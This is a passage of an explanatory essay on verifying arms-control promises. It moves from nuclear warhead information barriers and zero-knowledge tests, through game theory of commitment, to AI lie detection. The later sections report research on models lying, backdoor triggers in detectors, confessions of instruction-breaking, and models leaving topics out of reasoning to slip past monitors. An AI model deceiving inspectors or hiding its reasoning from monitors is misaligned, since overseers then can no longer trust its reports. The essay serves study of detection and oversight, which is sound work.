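In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could check plutonium from dismantled weapons. They considered every measurement method they could identify. Shea (2001) writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that all of them could have revealed weapon secrets if inspectors had seen the raw data. The partners therefore developed an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result.

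*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. A sealed container goes into a shielded chamber, where detectors record its neutrons and gamma rays. A simple computer then checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether the plutonium's mass exceeds an agreed minimum. A display shows a yes or a no.

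The computer has no hard drive and holds the secret readings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone tries to get into the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power.

Any large enough lump of suitable plutonium would pass these thresholds, so passing does not prove that an object came from a warhead. The alternative is the template approach, in which the device compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

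Britain and Norway later built a simpler barrier together. It checked for cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapons material, and showed a green or red light. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them. In a working paper, the UK government (2010) therefore expected both inspectors and their hosts to make sure that the inspectors learned nothing sensitive.

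Britain and Norway held a trial inspection in 2008 and 2009. Norway played a nuclear power and dismantled a mock bomb while British inspectors watched. The inspectors asked to measure the bomb outside its container. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

### Authentication and certification

When an information barrier is used to measure a warhead, both sides have to trust the device. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, distinguishes two checks. Authentication assures the inspectors that the device works as specified and that nobody has altered it to change the results. Certification assures the host that the device does not reveal secrets.

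To certify the device, the host checks whether it leaks information through radio signals, sound or timing. If the device finishes counting unusually quickly, for example, the object inside must be a strong source of radiation.

To authenticate a device, inspectors can buy parts anonymously, X-ray them, and take randomly chosen devices to their own laboratory to pull apart. Ordinary performance tests can't find what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes a device work properly during tests and give false results in real use. Inspectors have to do their random checks before a device measures a secret object, because they can't take it away afterward.

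The Trilateral Initiative's designers tried to deal with hidden switches by giving the device an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified material and see all the data. The measuring equipment had no direct link to the security circuits, so it should have behaved the same way in open and secure modes. But Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information. The unclassified test material might also be quite unlike the secret components that inspectors wanted to check.

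Each host country was going to make the devices used on its territory, and Shea called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task. The partners had also not decided what would happen if an object failed. The American and Russian governments ended the initiative in 2002 without putting it into force, partly because the United States wanted to submit intact weapon components, while Russia wanted to melt its components into two-kilogram balls first.

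### Comparing warheads without recording their secrets

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret data. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a way to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here, the host claims that an object is identical to a reference warhead.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The host fires neutrons through the object at a row of detectors. The number reaching each detector depends on the material in the way, so the pattern could reveal the warhead's design and must be kept secret. Before the inspectors arrive, the host gives each detector a hidden starting count, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

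This example has two detectors and a target of 1,200, with invented counts for the objects:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden starting count | 500 | 800 |
| Neutrons passing through a real warhead | 700 | 400 |
| Total for the real warhead | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Neutrons passing through a fake | 900 | 400 |
| Total for the fake | 1,400 | 1,200 |

The inspectors see only the totals. They can't learn anything about the design from a row of 1,200s, because they would see the same totals if the beam had passed through empty air and the detectors had started at zero. Each total varies randomly by about 35 (the square root of 1,200), so 1,400 is clearly too high to be chance.

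The host could try to cheat by giving detector A a starting count of 300, so that the fake also reaches 1,200. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, there is a 50% chance that it ends up behind the reference warhead. In that case, detector A shows 1,000 for the reference warhead and 1,400 for the fake.

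If the inspectors repeat this five times with newly prepared detectors and notice every mismatch, a cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of never being caught. The host also risks revealing something about the warhead through the mismatched totals.

The inspectors still need a reference warhead they believe is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) suggests choosing a nuclear weapon at random and trusting it because of where it came from. A government is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on for defence, particularly if it does not know which warhead the inspectors will choose.

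### What the tests have shown

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes. To avoid electronic tampering, they used tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The matching pattern passed. The test easily caught three fakes, in which the researchers had reversed the pattern or added or removed a steel cube. The result was borderline for a fourth fake, in which they had replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one. A genuine object would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time.

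Engel and Danagoulian used a different method, in which the host puts a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam. Inspectors can compare two objects measured through the same filter, but can't easily work out what either contains. Kowitt and colleagues combined such a filter with an information barrier that has no digital electronics. Their circuit has about 500 parts, all large enough to check individually, and only 15 carry signals that might contain secrets. It measured a difference between highly enriched and depleted uranium that chance alone would produce about once in a billion tests.

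They have not yet tested it on plutonium or on anything shaped like a real warhead, and they acknowledge that someone could still tamper with the parts. One safeguard is for the inspectors to supply n copies and let the host choose two to leave intact and take apart the rest. If the inspectors have rigged two copies, the chance that neither is examined is 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 with ten copies.

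Measurements that each give inspectors only one number can still reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated X-ray measurements of this kind and used 1,030 of them to reconstruct the layers inside simple spheres. They assumed that the objects were symmetrical and that the position of the centre was known, but the result suggests that an agreement should limit the number of measurements as well as what each one shows.

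### Building a lie detector for two rivals

The parties to an AI agreement could borrow many of these methods. They could agree on a design, make several copies and let each side take some apart. If there were many parties, an international organisation might build and store the machines. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 33 treaties and found that states inspect each other in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties, while an organisation's inspectors carry out almost half of inspections under multilateral ones.

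A polygraph is simple enough for both sides to check in this way, but a machine-learning detector is much harder to check because its behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values. Engineers can confirm that two copies of the program are identical, but both might contain the same hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the program rate anyone who says it as truthful. Hidden triggers cause the same problem in other AI models.

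To calibrate the machine, each side could supply volunteers who lie or tell the truth about facts that both governments can check. This would be similar to the open mode of the Trilateral Initiative's device. Nothing in the machine's input, including names, uniforms and the room, should reveal whether a session is for calibration or is a real interview.

The parties would also have to agree on the questions in advance. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million, so inspectors who could ask anything might locate a secret military base by asking whether it was north of one river, then east of another. A short fixed list would prevent this, but would also let witnesses rehearse. The parties could instead agree on a long list and draw a few questions at random for each interview.

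Another option is to put an AI examiner behind the barrier. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how trusted AI systems could check whether parties are keeping a deal without revealing the sensitive information the systems see. Such an examiner could follow up evasive answers and report only whether it had found a violation. But both governments would have to trust its judgement as well as its security. Forethought concedes that automated negotiation, a related idea, can't yet be made secure enough for high-stakes use.

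Showing inspectors only a red or green light would hide the recordings, but it would not always protect the host's secrets. When a warhead passes, the inspectors learn only that the host's declaration was true. Similarly, a green light after an official denies having a covert project only makes the denial more credible. A red light, however, suggests that there is a project, and the machine will sometimes show one for an honest witness.

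The parties could reduce this problem by showing only one result for a whole group. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% tests 100 witnesses, and a light turns red only if the detector flags at least 11 of them. If everyone is honest and the errors are independent, the chance of a red light is about 1%. If ten are lying, it is about 92%. Nobody would learn which individuals had failed, which would give some protection to honest witnesses like the Iraqi scientists.

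However, if only two of the 100 were lying, the light would turn red about 5% of the time. Inspectors would also lose the leads that Orlansky hoped to get from interviews, because a group result would not show whose answers to follow up.

Deciding whether to keep the recordings is another difficulty. INF inspectors and their hosts could both keep the neutron data, whereas an information barrier erases its readings. A recording of an official's face, voice or brain activity may reveal more than whether one answer was true, and better software might extract more later. Erasing it would protect the official but make it hard for an honest government to challenge a false alarm. The parties could lock recordings in a store that needs a key from each side, as the INF Treaty required for equipment, and open it only to settle a dispute. The host would still have to trust that nobody had made a copy.

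### There is no reference copy of a lie

These precautions could show that a machine follows its agreed design and leaks nothing, but not that the design detects lies. Warhead inspectors can identify plutonium-239 by its gamma rays, which have the same energies in every country, but nobody has found an equivalent sign of lying in people.

Inspectors also have no equivalent of the warhead from a randomly chosen missile to use as a reference. A recording of an official lying on request about something harmless, such as a birthplace, would be no better a guide to a real denial than the lies of laboratory volunteers. To get a better reference, inspectors would need a recording of an official lying about a real state secret, and the host would have to admit that the official had lied.

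Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a project that largely avoids this problem. About 40 people met in Berkeley to plan equipment that would check a state's declarations about its AI data centres without relying on either side's chips. Despite the name, the equipment would test what computers had done, so nobody would need to know what an official believed.

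Repeating a test is also less useful with people than with warheads. Each time inspectors measure a fake warhead with newly prepared detectors, they have another chance to catch the host, but a witness who has learned to beat a lie detector may beat it the same way every time.

The two sides could settle a disagreement about a missile canister by opening it, but inspectors would have to search for the secret project to settle a disagreement about a lie detector's result.

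## A leader's promise under a perfect lie detector

Suppose someone built a perfect lie detector, which catches every lie, even from people who have trained to beat it, and never flags an honest answer. A head of government takes the test, as Gerard wanted leaders to do, and says, "We will not race to build superintelligence." The machine shows that the leader means it. A rival government then knows what the leader intends today, but it also needs to know whether the leader will still want to keep the promise when breaking it would be advantageous.

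### What a truthful answer could settle

In July 1914 Germany backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia and badly misjudged whether Russia and Britain would fight. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war*, considers why German leaders did not simply ask the two countries. They had no reason to believe the answer. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia might have said the same thing even if it planned to back down.

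States usually prove their resolve by doing something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and this can itself lead to war. With a perfect detector, Russia could have proved its resolve without mobilising.

A government could also use the detector to show that it believes a conclusion without revealing the evidence. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not explain this estimate without exposing its plans. If a Japanese general had passed a test on the estimate, the Tsar might have compromised, provided nobody asked what the estimate depended on.

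Some governments would refuse to take part. In 1914, Germany's chancellor avoided asking Britain direct questions, partly because asking would have made Germany look like the aggressor. A state that is bluffing also has good reason to refuse, because a rival that knows the least the state would accept can demand everything else.

The truth can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted, and went to war after it grew more confident that it could not satisfy him. With a perfect detector, Britain might have learned this sooner, which would have been very useful but would not have helped keep the peace. Similarly, a leader might admit under the test that their country will race regardless of what others do, and the rival might then race too or attack first.

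### Two games with the same promise

Two simple games show when a sincere promise is enough. In each, two states choose whether to race or show restraint, and higher payoffs are better.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both show restraint | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Restraint while the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Racing while the rival shows restraint | 3 | 5 |

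In the first game, a state is better off racing only if its rival races. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. Two states that each put the probability at 60% would both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Fearon thinks two states could easily solve it by talking. But a state that planned to race would also want its rival to hold back, since it would then get 3 instead of 2. So it would promise restraint too, which makes an ordinary promise weaker evidence than it seems. A perfect detector solves this problem because once both leaders have passed, each can be confident that the other will hold back, and each does best by keeping their own promise.

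The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, 5 instead of 4 if the rival shows restraint and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. A leader who understood this and cared only about these payoffs could not sincerely promise restraint. A leader who passes the test must have another reason to hold back, such as a moral objection to racing, or must not have worked out how much there is to gain. The rival then has to guess whether that will last. The promise also gives the rival no reason to hold back, because racing against a state that keeps its word yields 5 instead of 4.

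This is the commitment problem, and Fearon stresses that it can arise even when states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. In 1914 Austria and Germany feared what Russia would do in the Balkans as its army grew stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Even if the Tsar had passed a perfect lie detector test, Austria would still have faced a stronger Russia a few years later.

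A detector could at least help the two sides find out which game they are playing. Each government judges privately whether it would gain by racing alone, and inspectors could ask its leaders and their advisers about that judgment. If both sides truthfully say they would not gain, a sincere promise may be enough.

### How long can a violation go unnoticed?

States can sometimes sustain restraint in the second game if they play it repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race forever. Let T be a state's payoff per round while it is cheating, R its payoff per round from mutual restraint, and P its payoff per round when both race. The discount factor d is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, and k is the number of rounds before the rival discovers the cheating.

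An honest state gets R in every round, which is worth R ÷ (1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T for k rounds and P after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] ÷ (1 − d). Honesty is at least as good when:

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k

Rearranging this gives the condition for restraint:

d^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 2), or one-third. If d is 0.9, restraint holds as long as the rival discovers cheating within 10 rounds, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35 and 0.9^11 is about 0.31. If the payoff from cheating is 8 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to two-thirds and the limit falls to 3 rounds. With three-month rounds, that is a drop from two and a half years to nine months.

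Repeated questioning helps by making k smaller. A leader who promised restraint in March can return in June and say whether the country has started a forbidden training run since March. Because this question is about the past, a perfect detector can settle it if the leader knows the answer. Yearly interviews would be frequent enough if the gain from cheating is 5, but could come too late if it is 8.

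The leader may not know, so inspectors would also want to question other people. Suppose that in each round they have a probability s of discovering a violation. The same reasoning then gives:

s ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) ÷ [d(R − P)]

This is about 6% per round if cheating yields 5 and 22% if it yields 8. If 20 of a country's 20,000 AI researchers know about a covert project, inspectors with a perfect detector could reach these figures by questioning about 60 or 250 randomly chosen researchers per round, respectively.

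These small numbers are encouraging, because a state doesn't need to be certain of discovery to decide that cheating isn't worthwhile. But they hold only if the government has not kept the 20 insiders off the list and the detector makes no false accusations. At a 5% false positive rate, questioning 60 honest people would produce about three false alarms per round, and the rival could not start racing each time.

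### When one violation wins for good

The calculation also assumes that a state that cheats loses its advantage once its rival finds out. A state that has secretly built a much better AI system might keep part of its lead. If it still gets 3.5 per round after discovery, instead of 2, the longest delay that deters cheating falls from 10 rounds to 3. If it gets 3.9, even a one-round delay is too long. If it gets 4 or more, discovery after the first round of cheating can't deter it at all.

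Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once may not be alive to retaliate.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same concern to AI. He argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He also doubts that a state would accept monitoring if it expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage. Questions about plans might give an earlier warning, as Orlansky suggested, but a government could leave the decision until the last moment or limit it to people the inspectors rarely question.

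Powell shows how an expected change in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose a rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise by an amount D, and that fighting would destroy a share c of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it prefers to attack now when:

D × (1 − c) > c

For example, if war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the declining state attacks when it expects the rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough to justify an attack. By this reasoning, a full-scale nuclear war would not be worth fighting, but a limited attack on data centres might look worthwhile.

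In Powell's model, the rising state will want to renegotiate once it is stronger, and the declining state knows this. To prevent the attack, the rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but passing a lie detector test on that promise would not change the expected shift in power.

### How governments might respond to an imperfect detector

Real detectors miss some lies, and a government that knows this may lie more often. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Ederer and Min (2022) study a sender who wants the receiver to believe a claim whether or not it is true. The sender decides in advance how often to lie, and a detector catches each lie with a known probability. In the basic version of the model, the detector never flags a true statement.

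Suppose a government has 300 computing sites, 100 of which comply with a treaty. The rival knows these totals but not which sites comply, and it accepts a declaration of compliance only if the declaration is at least 50% likely to be true. The government truthfully declares the 100 compliant sites and lies about as many of the others as it can while the rival still accepts its declarations.

| Share of lies the detector catches | Lies told | Lies caught | Lies accepted |
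|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The rival accepts 200 declarations in every case, and half of them are false. A detector that catches half of all lies therefore leaves the rival no better off than having no detector. Once the detector catches more than half, the rival starts to benefit, because the government has no more violations to lie about.

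Two features of the model fit treaties poorly. First, when the detector catches a government lying, the only consequence is that the rival rejects that declaration. In reality, the rival might also stop believing the government's other declarations or leave the agreement. Second, the model assumes that the government sticks to the rate of lying it chose in advance. Ederer and Min find that if this commitment is weak enough, better detection benefits both sides from the start. They also cite a model by Dziuda and Salas in which the sender makes no such commitment and detection reduces lying. Even so, catching half of a government's lies would not necessarily halve the number it gets away with.

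### The trade-off between transparency and security

Frequent questioning could shorten the delay before discovery, but only if the host lets its officials answer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what states reveal when they prove that they are complying. In their model, one state might build up its arms and the other monitors it. An agreement is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to make cheating unattractive without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or by building up its own arms.

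If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat. The formula for restraint leads to the same conclusion. If the rival discovers cheating before the cheater gains anything, k is 0 and d^k is 1, so restraint holds however large the gain would have been.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in three very different arms races, which account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, for example, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy.

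Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The monitoring state therefore had a commitment problem too. In principle, American officials could have promised under a lie detector not to use the findings that way. They would probably have failed the test, since the United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow. Even if they had meant it, a later administration could still have used the information.

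Some technologies make the trade-off worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They consider how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors need to look. They also consider how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors might see.

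| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access for inspectors |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

AI seems to fit best in the bottom right. Large training clusters are easier to find than cyber weapons because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. But Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

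Lie detection could help with half of this problem. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may look the same from the outside, but the person in charge knows what is in it. Similarly, the operators of a data centre know what they are running. If they could prove they were telling the truth, inspectors might not need to examine the code.

Questioning the operators could still expose other secrets, although a few fixed questions might expose less than a tour of the building. The operators could also truthfully say in the morning that the computers were forecasting the weather, then start a forbidden training run in the evening.

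### Promises that do not depend on honesty

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. These words would be much more useful than a lie detector, because people who said them could no longer change their minds.

Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner might sincerely promise not to, and even pass a lie detector test, but would have little reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can blackmail him. This gives the prisoner a reason to keep his promise after he is released, which passing a lie detector test doesn't.

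States once exchanged hostages for a similar reason. In a modern version, each state might put some of its most valuable data centres where the other could disable them. States can also make a violation impossible or useless. Schelling suggests that if two countries agree not to use an island for military purposes, they may have to make the island unusable. An AI agent built to refuse orders that would break a treaty would be another commitment device.

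Automatic penalties are another option. In Schelling's example, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will not pay more than $16,000, and loses $5,000 if he does. Two states could each deposit money with a third country and lose it if they race. In the second game, a penalty worth 1.5 would reduce the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3.5, below the 4 from mutual restraint. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which a sincere promise is useful again.

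The states would still need a way to establish that someone had cheated. Schelling also warns that the other party to a bet might agree to cancel it, so a violator might persuade the third country to return the money. And a state that expected a permanent lead in AI might be willing to pay the penalty.

A reliable lie detector could let a treaty penalise the decision to start a forbidden training run before the run begins. Schelling argues that threats have to concern visible acts, because nobody can observe intentions. With a detector, inspectors could ask officials about their plans and tell whether the answers were honest.

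Schelling also recommends dividing a large exchange into small steps. If two people agree to give a million dollars each to the Red Cross, either might back out after the other has paid. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks much at a time. States could limit AI development in stages and question each other's officials after each stage, as long as cheating at any single stage would not give a state a decisive lead.

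Governments can also use costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a price, often one that rises if the government goes back on its word. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds for AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are costs that a government accepts from the start, such as building facilities to test AI systems.
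- Instalment costs continue into the future, such as the cost of accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come at the beginning, but a government can recover them over time through its later actions. One example is investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

A perfect lie detector could replace some of these signals. A government that is spending money only to show that it is sincere could take the test instead. But sunk costs do little to hold it to a promise later, because the money is gone whether or not it keeps the promise. Tying hands can make a promise harder to break, and a leader who took the test on live television might face more anger after breaking it. But the leader could also cite the test as proof that the promise had been sincere and say that circumstances had changed.

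### When the leader leaves office

Other countries can't learn the next leader's intentions from the current leader's sincere promise. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each round that a new leader will take over in one of the countries and end the agreement. The current leaders have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, so d in the formula falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The longest delay that still deters cheating falls from 10 rounds to 5 if the payoff from cheating is 5, and from 3 rounds to 1 if the payoff is 8.

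An agreement could require new leaders to take the test soon after entering office. This would not stop them from abandoning their predecessor's promise, but the other side would learn of the change sooner. Inspectors might also question opposition leaders before an election, although few countries would welcome that.

Domestic rivalries can undermine a leader's promise even if nobody leaves office. Powell describes a model in which the faction in power chooses war because victory would improve its chances of staying there. The country as a whole would be better off with peace, but its factions can't make binding promises to share the benefits. A head of government might therefore sincerely promise restraint, then break the promise to hold on to power.

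Lie detection could also affect who becomes leader. The economist David Friedman points out that a working detector would help politicians who are good at believing whatever suits them. A president who had come to see a secret training run as defensive research could sincerely deny that the country was racing.

In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that a change of leadership can lead rivals to accept arms control by creating uncertainty. States that used to rely on informal understandings may sign a lightly monitored agreement as a precaution, while states that used to expect deception may take a chance on one with intensive monitoring. A lie detector could help the states that expected deception decide whether to take that chance with the new leader.

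## Lie detectors for AI systems

Inspectors who have a copy of an AI model can ask it a question, reset it, and ask again with one word changed, as often as they like. Resetting the model erases its memory of the question, whereas a head of government who takes a lie detector test remembers the questions and can prepare for the next session. Inspectors can also record the model's internal calculations while it answers.

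Testing AI systems avoids some of the practical problems with testing people. Checking a detector's false positive rate takes about 3,000 honest interviews, which would be a huge undertaking with diplomats, but a model can give 3,000 answers in an afternoon.

Testing many copies of a model does not provide independent evidence, however, because a detector that misreads one copy will probably misread the others in the same way. A copy can also report only what it learned in training or can look up in its notes. If a host deletes the logs of a forbidden project and presents a fresh copy of the model that worked on it, the copy can honestly deny that the project existed, just as Ambassador Dobrynin honestly denied in 1962 that there were offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba.

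Inspectors may learn more by asking what a model would do than by asking what it has done. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman suggested asking a model whether it can think of any situation in which a copy of it would lie or hide a flaw in software. Researchers could then put a copy in that situation and watch what it does, which nobody can do to check a president's promise.

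### Reading activations with a probe

A language model works out each word through a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. A deception probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model's output is deceptive. A common version takes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

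Each x is an activation. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. They then choose the probability above which the probe reports a lie.

The best-known test comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that checks AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), its researchers trained probes on one of Meta's Llama models, using simple examples such as statements the model made when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic lies. In one scenario, the model played a stock trader who had acted on an inside tip and hid this from a manager.

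The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Apollo still thought probes were not good enough for a robust defence. Ordinary conversations are also an easy comparison. In a treaty inspection, an honest model might be withholding legitimate secrets, and a probe could mistake that for deception.

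*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a detector can score highly and still miss many deceptive cases when false alarms are kept rare. The researchers took records of Google's Gemini working as an agent, ran them through a smaller model, and applied probes to the smaller model's activations. A probe for outright falsification scored 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases when it wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% reduced detections by two-thirds, to 18.9%. A combined detector that also looked for concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% false-alarm rate.

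If one case in 1,000 were deceptive, a flag from the falsification probe would be right about 3% of the time at the 2% setting and 2% of the time at the stricter one. Raising the threshold made flags less reliable here because it reduced detections by a larger proportion than false alarms, whereas it usually makes them more reliable.

These probes never read Gemini's own activations, so they could detect only what was visible in the record of its work. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors on 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models whose weights anyone can download. The detectors consistently missed some types of lie, especially when the conversation alone did not reveal that the model was lying. It usually would not reveal a false denial of secret research.

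Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used the Liars' Bench data in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to study how much of a model an auditor needs to see. They gave their probes the text of each reply, then the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, then one layer of activations after another, starting nearest the output. Access to the first of these layers made the crucial difference, and more data or a larger probe helped modestly. Access to more layers did not always help with types of lie missing from the training data.

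A host might release one layer's activations more willingly than a whole model, because the model is worth a lot of money and may have military uses. But the inspectors would need to know the activations were genuine. In a separate experiment with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. Deeper access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. One layer might therefore be enough to detect a model's lies but not enough to detect that the host had supplied false activations.

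### Follow-up questions and confessions

Inspectors can test a model for lying even if they can only exchange messages with it. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions after each suspected lie, then used a simple classifier to predict from the answers whether the model had lied. They trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 told on request, and found that it also worked on some other models and other kinds of lie. Much more capable models have appeared since then, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a model that a state would want to use to deceive inspectors.

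Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehavior. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that gave its answer and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

The researchers then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke its instructions in 10% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit almost half of its violations. A model can also confess only to faults it recognises.

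Confession training is most useful to a developer who wants to know the truth. A government with a covert project would have no reason to train its models this way and could train them to stay silent. Inspectors might train a copy of the model to confess, but they would need its weights, and hosts will be less willing to hand those over than anything else.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can compare the reasoning with the answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that it should not mention a second data centre and then answers that there is only one, the monitor can detect the lie from the text alone, without a probe.

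This works only while models put the relevant reasoning into words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been tracking whether they still do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

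According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the previous best model tested, the figure was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

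In their own reports, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI described a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning. A model might need that much reasoning to plan how to conceal a research programme for months, but not to give a one-word denial.

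### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers with a lie detector may want to use it during training to discourage lying. Patel objected that someone who got a shock whenever a polygraph caught them lying might just become a better liar. Shulman replied that researchers can test this by training a model to say that the sky is green while a detector monitors it, and checking whether the detector stops working.

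*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes an experiment by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each containing some facts, a user's question, and two possible replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts.

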